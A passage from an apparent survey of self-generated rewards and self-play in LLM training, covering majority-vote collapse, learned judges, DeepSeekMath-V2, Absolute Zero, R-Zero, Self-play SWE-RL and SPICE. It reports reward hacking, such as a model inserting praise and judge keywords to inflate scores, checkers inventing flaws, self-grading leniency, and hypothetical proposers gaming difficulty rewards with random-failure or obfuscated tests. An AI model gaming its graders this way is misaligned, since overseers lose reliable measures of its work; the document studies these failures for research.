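Each full round multiplies the odds of the winning answer, p ÷ (1 − p), by e^(1/β). This factor is always greater than 1 and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts, 15 in 30% and something else in 10%, and the right answer is 15. Set β to about 1.44, so that each round doubles the odds:

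| Round | Odds of answering 12 | Share answering 12 (wrong) | Share answering 15 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 85.7% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 12 | 92.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 48 | 98.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,536 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

The average reward equals the share of attempts answering 12, so it climbs from 0.6 to almost 1 while accuracy falls from 30% to almost zero. A developer watching only the reward would think the run was going well. Once all the attempts in a group give 12, every advantage is zero and the loop cannot correct the error. If 15 had started with the 60% share, the same arithmetic would have made the model reliably right.

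In practice, each update moves only part of the way towards the best new model. He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's share still converges to 100%, provided that the same answer keeps winning and each update makes some progress. They tested this on four problems with 1,024 attempts per step. On one, the winning answer's share rose from 12.7% of attempts to 39.4% after ten steps, 91.1% after 20 and 99.8% after 50. With only eight attempts per step, as in ordinary training, chance could change the winner of a close vote, so the first condition is less likely to hold.

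The end state is the same as ReST-EM's target, except that the vote, rather than an answer key, decides which solutions are kept. He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards by showing that most of them compare the model's predictions with a reference distribution in the same mathematical way. Their proof does not cover models that judge open-ended answers.

### Rise and fall

Sharpening helps as long as the answers the model gives most often are mostly right. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using the real answers and once using majority votes among the model's own answers. At first the votes worked at least as well as the real answers. Then the vote-trained model's scores on three competition benchmarks began to fall, while its reward kept rising.

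The researchers varied four settings for each of five rewards, including the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination they could find lasted about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What scores well | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
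| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole attempt | A high product of token probabilities | Answers become too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | The model repeats itself |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | The model repeats itself |

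The last three failures follow from the formulas. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35, while one of 100 tokens at 0.95 each has a total of 0.006. The shorter answer therefore gets about 60 times the reward, even though the model was less sure of each token. Averaging removes this bias but rewards padding. Adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.99 to an answer of 100 tokens at 0.9 raises the typical probability from 0.90 to 0.98 without improving the answer.

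He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

They call the collapse "inevitable", which goes slightly beyond the evidence. A version of Qwen that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training, while the corresponding base model had collapsed by step 200. The experiments used small models, mostly on mathematics. The proof also treats each problem separately, but in practice training on one problem changes the answers to others, for better or worse.

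Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with real answers. The researchers therefore suggest that a short run with votes could show which model is worth training, using less than a fifth of the tokens. They say this needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires the real answers.

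### Small sets of problems

Whether the model collapsed depended on the dataset's size. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. With 32 or 128 problems, performance held steady even after the votes had become nearly unanimous. With 512 or more, the model collapsed. They argue that memorising a few answers changes the model only locally, while becoming overconfident about thousands of problems changes how it approaches all of them. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems stayed closer to its original version than the one trained on 512.

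This helps to explain why TTRL worked. The AIME 2024 set has only 30 problems, taken from two 15-problem exams. MATH-500 is close in size to the 512-problem set on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it, whereas 600 steps of 32 problems each amount to about 37 passes through a set of 512.

In one test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Within 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right. The model became certain of its wrong answers, but its scores on AIME and AMC still rose, so it can't have improved by learning correct answers. It may have learned something more general, such as finishing its solutions in the expected format, which earlier work has credited with much of the early gain from confidence rewards. As with random rewards, the rising scores aren't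 evidence that the labels were good.

Voting on a small set is a reasonable way to adapt a model to a particular exam, but it can't replace a large training set, because the protection disappears as problems are added.

### Checking by an easier procedure

A model can also grade its own answer by checking it instead of solving the problem again. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding 3 × 7 + 25 takes some search, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

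He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model proposed an expression and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. That verdict became the reward. This worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had begun to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

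The recovery is encouraging because votes and confidence rewards produced nothing similar. But the result covers a single puzzle, and a program can check its sums perfectly, so nobody needs a model to check them. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80% and succeeded with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base model learned with only one.

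### Judges with a list of criteria

For open-ended work such as the investment briefing, the usual grader is a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several ways of getting a verdict from such a grader. The team trained a model to imitate the software that agents use by predicting what a terminal, a web page or a phone would show after a given command.

In the simplest version, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system. Training barely made progress, because the judge too often rejected predictions that were almost or exactly right. In another version, the judge saw the real output and two predictions, one from the model in training and one from the model as it was at the start, and chose the prediction closer to the real output. Training progressed slowly. When both predictions were plausible, the judge's choice was unstable,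 and a single win or loss gave little information.

The version that trained steadily used a written list of criteria. The judge gave 1 to 5 points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier events, realism and overall quality. For some tasks, a program also checked the prediction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, though, because this version also used a finer scale and the program checks.

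### Judges trained together with the agent

An agent trained with a fixed judge can learn only from differences between answers that the judge can detect. Once all the agent's answers score well, the scores no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. The agent may also find answers that the judge overrates. Several systems therefore train the judge along with the agent.

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They first compared three graders: a program that checked for the exact wording of the known answer, a fixed judge, and a judge that shared its weights with the agent and so improved with it. Both judges produced better agents than the program did, and the judge with shared weights produced the best one.

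The full system, Agentic Self-Learning, uses one model to write questions, answer them and judge the answers, and trains each role in turn. The question writer gets a higher reward when the judge's scores vary across attempts at the same question, since this suggests a useful level of difficulty.

When the researchers left out the judge's training, this arrangement broke down in the third cycle. The question writer had learned to produce questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The judge could not assess attempts at these questions, so its scores became close to random. Because random scores are mixed, the question writer received high rewards, but the agent stopped improving.

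Training the judge on the new questions and answers largely prevented this, and the agent improved for longer before levelling off. Sun and colleagues then added a small amount of checking data based on real answers, equal to 1% of an earlier project's training set, and the agent improved further, so the judge had been limiting it. The paper is unclear about how much outside information like this the other rounds used. It says the judge's training data contains scores the judge gave earlier, but also describes its reward as coming from rule-based checks.

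### J-Zero

If a judge learns from its own verdicts, its mistakes can reinforce themselves, much as a wrong majority does. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid this by ranking answers according to how they were produced. Their system has a Challenger that writes hard tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Judge learns from two kinds of pairs:

- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well.
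- An answer assembled from smaller parts ranks above one written in a single go. The Challenger splits the task up, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results.

The Judge gives each answer a number J, and training adjusts these numbers to make the assumed rankings likely under the formula

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(J(A) − J(B)))

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the assumed rankings. Its judgments matched the first kind in 87.9% of cases at the start, but this fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both roles. They matched the second kind in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, because splitting a task doesn't help a Solver that can't answer the parts. Most of these early rankings were therefore backwards, and the first kind had to make up for them. Agreement on the second kind passed 50% in the fourth round and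 later reached 70% to 80%.

Averaged over two model sizes, J-Zero beat R-Zero, a self-play system that relies on majority votes, by 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and by 8.0 on open-ended ones. It also kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. For the smaller model, the average scores were:

| Version | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
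| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a trained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the Judge clearly helped, especially on open-ended tasks, but the version with a fixed Judge already achieved about four-fifths of the total gain on checkable answers and three-fifths on open-ended tasks. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model built from a large collection of preferences, although the paper describes the system as starting from "zero data". R-Zero had no such reward model, so much of J-Zero's lead may come from the human preferences used to build it. The open-ended benchmarks also use models as judges, which could favor some of the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

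### A checker for the checker

The strongest results with a learned judge are in mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained one model to check proofs and then used it to train another to write them.

The checker lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the checker earned

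1 − |its score − the experts' score|

This lets the checker earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, DeepSeek had experts grade the checker's reports, then used those grades to train a second checker to decide whether the flaws in a report exist and justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the first checker's reward by this verdict. The average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the second checker measured this quality, and its verdicts had been part of the training reward.

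The proof writer also has to assess its own proof. Its reward, apart from a check of the format, is

0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own assessment

A perfect proof with a sound self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model admits the errors and explains them well, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The checker examines each new proof many times, and the second checker reviews every report of a flaw. If it confirms enough reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling altogether, and DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with expert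 judgement.

Mathematicians graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computing, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, then up to 16 rounds of revision.

This is much better evidence for learned judges than a benchmark graded by another model. But both checkers started from expert grades, so it doesn't show that a model can learn to judge from scratch. Proofs also suit the method unusually well, because a reviewer can confirm a specific flaw more easily than find one. If a judge pointed out a flaw in a business plan, people might have no way to settle whether it was really a flaw.

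### Leniency and self-praise

DeepSeek added the honesty reward to DeepSeekMath-V2 because its proof writer, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found errors. This fits the common concern that models grade their own output too generously. But Shao and colleagues also report that models trained only on final answers often accept faulty proofs in general, so some of this may be leniency towards all proofs. Separating the two effects would require comparing a model's grades for its own proofs with its grades for equally flawed proofs by others.

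A model can also learn which phrases raise its judge's scores. During the training of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model began to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The Qwen team responded with three changes. It mixed the judge's scores with the results of program checks in a ratio of nine to one. It had the judge sort the content by type, so that anything with only one correct form had to match exactly and praise there earned nothing. It also passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning couldn't affect the score.

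Praise can't change the results of the program checks, but these checks have limited weight. The judge's scores and the program's results both go up to 25 points. If the ratio describes their weights in a combined score, failing the program check lowers the score by 2.5 points, and praise that raised the judge's average from, say, 3.4 to 4 out of 5 would make up for that loss. Exact matching is a stronger defence where it applies, for example to the contents of a known file. It doesn't work for a page of invented search results, because many different predictions would be acceptable, so the judge still has to score them.

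## Agents write their own tasks (from May 2025)

Even with a good grader, training needs tasks that the agent can still learn from. Experts charge hundreds or thousands of dollars to write each task, and an agent stops learning from a task once it succeeds every time. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added the more speculative worry that if models come to surpass people, they may have little left to learn from the tasks people can think of.

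Starting in May 2025, several groups had models write tasks as well as attempt them. Researchers call the model that writes the tasks the proposer or challenger, and the model that attempts them the solver. One model often plays both roles, with different instructions for each.

This resembles AlphaZero's self-play, except that the proposer has to come up with sound tasks without fixed rules like those of chess. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) requires each task to be feasible, verifiable and difficult. A model can easily fail at any of these. It may ask an agent to return an order that doesn't exist, write a checker that accepts anything, or set a problem that the solver always gets right.

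### Absolute Zero

The simplest way to get a trustworthy answer is to have a computer work it out. In Absolute Zero, each task comes from a short Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and drops any result above 10. The input [2, 7, 4] then gives [4, 8]. Hiding different parts gives three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
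|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output | An input | Runs the program on that input and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Some input-output pairs and a short description | A program | Runs it on pairs the solver has not seen |

For abduction, Python has to run the program because several inputs can be right. In the example, [2, 4] also gives [4, 8]. One round of training works as follows:

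1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer.
3. The same model attempts the task several times, and Python checks the attempts.
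4. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but 0 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. A broken proposal earns −1.
5. The algorithm updates the model on its work in both roles.

The loop started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small programming model, improved its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its final score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-collected problems. Although every training task was about code, the mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and the coding average by only 5.0.

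The mathematics gain is hard to interpret because random rewards have also raised mathematics scores in Qwen2.5 models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points overall from Absolute Zero, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems. Part of the Qwen gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had. Zhao and colleagues also reported that the Llama version occasionally wrote alarming chains of thought, and they called for work on safer training.

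### Self-Challenging Agents

Python can settle what a program returns, but it can't tell whether an agent has changed a flight booking as the customer asked. For that, somebody has to write a checker, and Zhou and colleagues gave this job to the model too. Their procedure is:

1. The challenger explores the environment with its tools, for example by looking up customers and orders.
2. It writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. Everything except the instruction is code.
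3. The system runs the example solution and the failure cases through the checker. It keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails.
4. A copy of the same model attempts the remaining tasks, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that pass.

Most drafts were rejected. When Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the challenger, wrote only an instruction and a checker, the checker ran in 47.7% of drafts. Only 9.5% of drafts passed when the model also had to write a solution that the checker accepted, and 5.2% passed when it had to write failure cases as well.

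One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at tasks made in each of these ways. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but more attempts passed without doing the job. Some checkers even approved an agent that had done nothing. This happened because the requirement selects for lenient checkers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft checkers accept everything, and that the other 950 accept their own example solution one time in ten. All 50 lenient checkers pass the filter but only 95 of the others do, so the lenient share grows from 5% to 34%. Requiring checkers to reject failure cases as well solves the problem, because a checker that accepts everything accepts those too. When the researcher read 50 attempts at tasks made this way, none were false successes.

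Many false failures remained, mostly because the instructions left out details. A customer might ask to return "one of my latest orders", while the checker accepts only one particular order. Code can't easily detect this, because the same model wrote the example solution, which already specifies the right order.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks, with about 12,000 attempts. Its average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%:

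| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| Retail customer service | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Airline customer service | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 23.5% |

Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the total gain, while customer service improved little. An older method, in which the model wrote only instructions and judged its own attempts, reached an average of 12.9%. Its challenger also didn't explore the environment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checking programs. The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared when a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the attempts to imitate (32.2% against 30.1%). Good tasks seem to matter most when no stronger model is available to demonstrate them.

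Zhou and colleagues didn't train the challenger, so its tasks did not get harder as the solver improved. The filter also narrowed the range of difficulty when the small model wrote the tasks, but not when the 70-billion-parameter model did. Variety again mattered more than repetition. Extra attempts at the same 200 tasks slightly lowered scores on the calculation benchmark, while extra attempts at 800 tasks raised them steadily.

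### R-Zero

Both of these systems run code to settle whether an attempt succeeded. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used no outside check at all. They made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn:

1. The Challenger writes a question and the Solver, held fixed for now, answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of attempts that agree with it.
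2. The Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty if the batch contains many similarly worded questions. GRPO then updates it.
3. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
4. GRPO trains the Solver on the remaining questions, treating the majority answer as correct, and the cycle starts again.

Like majority voting in general, the reward doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct. If five of ten attempts answer 12, the question earns the full reward even if 12 is wrong or the question makes no sense. The filter in step 3 gives some protection, because ambiguous questions tend to produce scattered answers. Without the filter, Qwen3-4B-Base's general reasoning score fell from 31.2 to 26.7, almost back to its level before training.

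After three rounds, the same model had gained 6.5 to 7.4 points on mathematics, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Training the Challenger helped. The Solver started at 42.6 and reached 49.9 with the full system, but only 45.0 with questions from an untrained Challenger. Huang told VentureBeat that the method avoids the work of finding, labelling and curating data. However, it has no way to detect wrong labels, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% as the questions got harder.

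### Self-play SWE-RL: planting a bug

In December 2025 a team led from Meta applied self-play to whole software projects. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained on old bug reports mostly learn to replay and refine what human developers did. They gave their model only a sandboxed repository with its dependencies installed, with no bug reports, list of tests or command for running them.

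The same model plants a bug and later repairs it, with a command line and a file editor in both roles. In the first role, it works out how to run the project's tests, breaks some of the code, and then removes or loosens tests that would reveal the damage. It submits five files:

| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `test_script.sh` | The commands that run the tests |
| `test_files.txt` | A list of test files, which the grader restores to their original versions before scoring a repair |
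| `test_parser.py` | A program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures |
| `bug_inject.diff` | The changes that break the code |
| `test_weaken.diff` | The changes that remove or loosen tests |

The fifth file makes the bug resemble real ones, which usually survive because no existing test catches them. Its reverse also serves as the solver's instruction. In sympy, for example, the model might delete the part of kernS that handles brackets, along with the test for (2*x)/(x-1). The solver would then receive a patch that restores the test and a request to make the code pass.

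Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs these consistency checks:

- The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser turns the test output into a usable list.
- A minimum number of tests pass on the original code.
- The bug changes a minimum number of code files.
- A minimum number of tests that used to pass now fail.
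- Weakening the tests makes some of these failures disappear.
- Every changed code file contributes to the bug. To test this, the system restores one file at a time and checks that at least one failing test passes again.

The last check stops the model from making irrelevant edits just to reach the minimum number of files. It also rejects some valid bugs. If every failing test depends on two broken files, restoring only one of them fixes no tests, so neither file appears to contribute to the bug.

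### Self-play SWE-RL: repairing it

The solver gets the broken code and the weakened tests, without the project's history. Once the solver submits a patch, the grader restores the listed test files and runs them. The solver earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.

The solver can see the tests, unlike in SWE-bench, so an agent could learn to pass them without properly repairing the code. Wei and colleagues saw no sign of this, but suggest keeping some tests private in future.

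Failed repairs are a second source of tasks. The system applies the failed patch on top of the original bug and gives the result to the solver as a new problem, which the paper calls a higher-order bug. A failed repair leaves plausible but wrong code, which is closer to the mistakes developers make than the obvious gap left by deleting code. The system doesn't build further bugs from failed repairs of higher-order bugs, since they would probably overlap with existing ones.

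The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails a consistency check
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the model had never seen such descriptions in self-play. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the gain there is well beyond chance.

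For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on human-written issue descriptions and their accompanying tests, using the same settings and environments. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The researchers conclude that self-generated tasks give a richer training signal than human-engineered ones.

Part of the advantage probably comes from a continuing supply of new tasks. When the researchers collected solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs and trained a model only to repair them, it did worse than a model that kept making new bugs. Training only on planting bugs lowered performance. The result doesn't show that the model can do without human work, because people wrote the repositories and most of the tests, and some of the planted bugs undo repairs that developers had made.

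### Instructions for better bugs

How much the solver learned depended on the proposer's instructions. When Wei and colleagues asked the model only to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the solver learned least from these. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to understand the project well enough to rebuild them. Alternating this instruction with one to look through the project's history and undo past changes worked best.

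Two other ideas failed. The model couldn't write good issue descriptions in ordinary language. It copied the test patch, contradicted itself and eventually repeated the same patterns. Training on only 23 repositories, all from the two benchmarks, was no better than training on a larger set of other projects. Knowing the tested projects well apparently didn't make up for the lack of variety.

### How hard should a task be?

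The three systems that train their proposer give it different rewards for the same solve rate. R-Zero's reward uses agreement with the majority answer instead of the true solve rate.

| Solve rate (for R-Zero, agreement) | Absolute Zero: 1 − s | Self-play SWE-RL: 1 − 1.8s | R-Zero: 1 − 2\|s − 0.5\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | cannot occur |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
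| 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL favour tasks that the solver solves once in eight tries over tasks that it solves half the time. R-Zero does the opposite. GRPO's update is strongest when half the tries succeed, which supports R-Zero's choice, but a hard task stays useful for longer as the solver improves.

The right task difficulty also depends on the grader. Absolute Zero can use hard tasks because Python's answer is correct however rarely the solver finds it. R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer as the pseudo-label, so if all eight sampled answers differ, the label is close to a random pick. Aiming for questions on which half the answers agree ensures that the majority answer carries some information.

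Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL rank valid tasks in the same order, because multiplying Absolute Zero's reward for a valid task by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives the reward in Self-play SWE-RL. Broken tasks earn −1 in both. An unsolved valid task earns 1 point more than a broken one in Absolute Zero, but only 0.2 more in Self-play SWE-RL. Finding the right difficulty therefore counts for more than passing the checks in Self-play SWE-RL.

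Their preference for hard tasks is also weaker than the table suggests, because the system only estimates the solve rate from a few attempts. If a task has a true solve rate of p and the solver makes eight attempts, Absolute Zero's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing. The formula gives 0.53 for p = 0.125 and 0.50 for p = 0.5, so the two tasks are worth almost the same to the proposer. The best target for p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues analyse this effect for their own reward and put the best target at around 0.2.

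Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, compared several of these rewards within a single system, using Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 35.8 before training:

| Proposer's reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's | 40.7 |
| 1 for any task with both successes and failures, otherwise 0 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero's | 43.6 |
| SPICE's own, highest when half the attempts are correct | 44.9 |

These results favour an even split, though not conclusively. The first row matches the overall score the paper reports elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero system, so it may reflect more than a change of reward. The last two rewards both peak at one-half, but SPICE's measures correctness against a known answer while R-Zero's measures agreement, which may explain the 1.3-point gap between them.

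When Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with +1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any that didn't, the agent did almost as well. They suspect that the proposer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. For example, a bug with a true solve rate of 20%, which is close to the ideal, goes unsolved in all eight attempts about 17% of the time and then gets a reward of −0.8. The instructions to remove large pieces of code may also have made the bugs hard enough already, leaving less for the reward to correct.

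### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

A deeper problem with a difficulty reward is that the proposer can get the best possible score from tasks the solver can't learn from. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the only way to beat a strong opponent is to play well. Wei and colleagues describe how a capable proposer might write a test that passes at random one time in four, which gives a nearly ideal solve rate whatever the solver does. If the system requires tests to give the same result every time, the test could compute its result from the exact text of the submitted code, which differs between attempts. If the proposer can't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody can find it.

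A less capable proposer could get stuck on one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits. The solve rate stays on target, but the solver practises only multiplication.

These strategies are theoretical, and the 32-billion-parameter model didn't use them. Wei and colleagues recommend stopping self-play well before a proposer could master the game, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also recommend basing the tasks on a large and varied body of real material, which makes it harder for the proposer to settle on a single trick.

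### The case for outside material

Wei and colleagues also argue more broadly for using real material. They imagine a person whose only contact with the world is a Python interpreter, which is the position of the model in Absolute Zero. This person could learn every detail of the language, but not how real programs handle payments or medical records, because none of that follows from the rules of Python. A model trained this way is limited to what it had already learned and what it can work out from the interpreter.

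SPICE adds two reasons. If a model's questions and answers aren't checked against outside information, the model trains on its own factual errors, and they accumulate. And if the proposer and the solver know the same things, the proposer has trouble writing questions that are new to the solver, so its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

A closed loop can still be useful. The interpreter can check an endless range of calculations, and Absolute Zero's mathematics results suggest that a model can become much better at reasoning without learning new facts. The argument that closed loops are limited applies most strongly to knowledge about the world and to the habits of particular professions.

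### SPICE

SPICE uses documents to give the proposer information that the solver lacks. The proposer, called the Challenger, receives a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question and an answer taken from the passage. The same model then acts as the solver, called the Reasoner, and answers the question eight times without seeing the passage. A program compares these answers with the Challenger's.

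One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger wrote a question whose answer, the Moon's diameter, was in the passage. Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about the distance from an alien planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The Reasoner had to infer that the moon and star look the same size in the sky and calculate the distance from their proportions.

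The Challenger and the Reasoner both improved during training. A fixed Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the Challenger's questions got harder. On a fixed Challenger's questions, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later Reasoners.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE scored 44.9, compared with 40.7 for Absolute Zero and 39.5 for R-Zero, which are both closed systems. It also beat a version with a fixed 32-billion-parameter Challenger, which scored 43.0, so a proposer that adapts to the solver can help more than a larger one. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SPICE's lead over the two closed systems fell to a little over 2 points. In a more direct test of the documents' effect, the 4B model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

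The documents don't guarantee correct answers, because the Challenger can misread a passage or write a question with more than one right answer. The program checks only whether the Reasoner's answer matches the Challenger's. SPICE also still depends on human writing, although ordinary web pages are much cheaper than expert-written tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written problems as examples.

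### Search Self-play

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, and searches Wikipedia for facts that lead to it. It then writes a question that connects these facts without naming the answer.

The proposer's reward is 1 − s, even when no attempt succeeds, so an unanswerable question would earn the maximum. To prevent this, the system first gives the solver every document that the proposer found and asks it to answer without searching. If it can't, the system discards the question. The solver then tries the remaining questions with only the search engine.

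Proposers can get around this check. One that has read five biographies could ask who was born first. The solver can answer easily from those five documents but has no chance when searching all of Wikipedia, because the question doesn't say which people it means. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed in unrelated documents, which would include other people's birth dates and expose the ambiguity. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average scores were:

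| Check on the questions | Simple questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| The proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Seven extra documents probably confused the solver and made the check less reliable. On questions that needed several facts, results were slightly worse than with no check.

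The full system raised the model's average across seven benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2. The solver soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions correctly, and its benchmark scores then began to fall.

The starting answers came from public training sets, so the system still depended on human choices of what to ask about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) removes this dependence by having the proposer choose both the question and the answer while it searches. *SearchMaster* (2026) points out a remaining problem with rewards based on the solve rate. A question can have a low solve rate without requiring a multi-step search, because an obscure fact on a single page can be as hard to find as one that takes five connected steps.

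### Small models and short tasks

The models in all these experiments are small by current standards. Self-Challenging Agents trained a model with 8 billion parameters, SPICE used models with 3 to 8 billion, R-Zero at most 8 billion, and Absolute Zero 3 to 14 billion. Search Self-play and Self-play SWE-RL used models with up to 32 billion, less than a tenth of the size of GLM 4.6, which Surge AI trained on its simulated shop.

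The evidence on whether larger models benefit more is mixed. In Absolute Zero, the programming models gained 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. In Search Self-play, the gains were 8.0 points at 7 billion, 2.1 at 14 billion and 3.4 at 32 billion, perhaps because the larger models already scored well on the benchmarks. Wei and colleagues couldn't extend their training much further because it became unstable and the model began to write gibberish.

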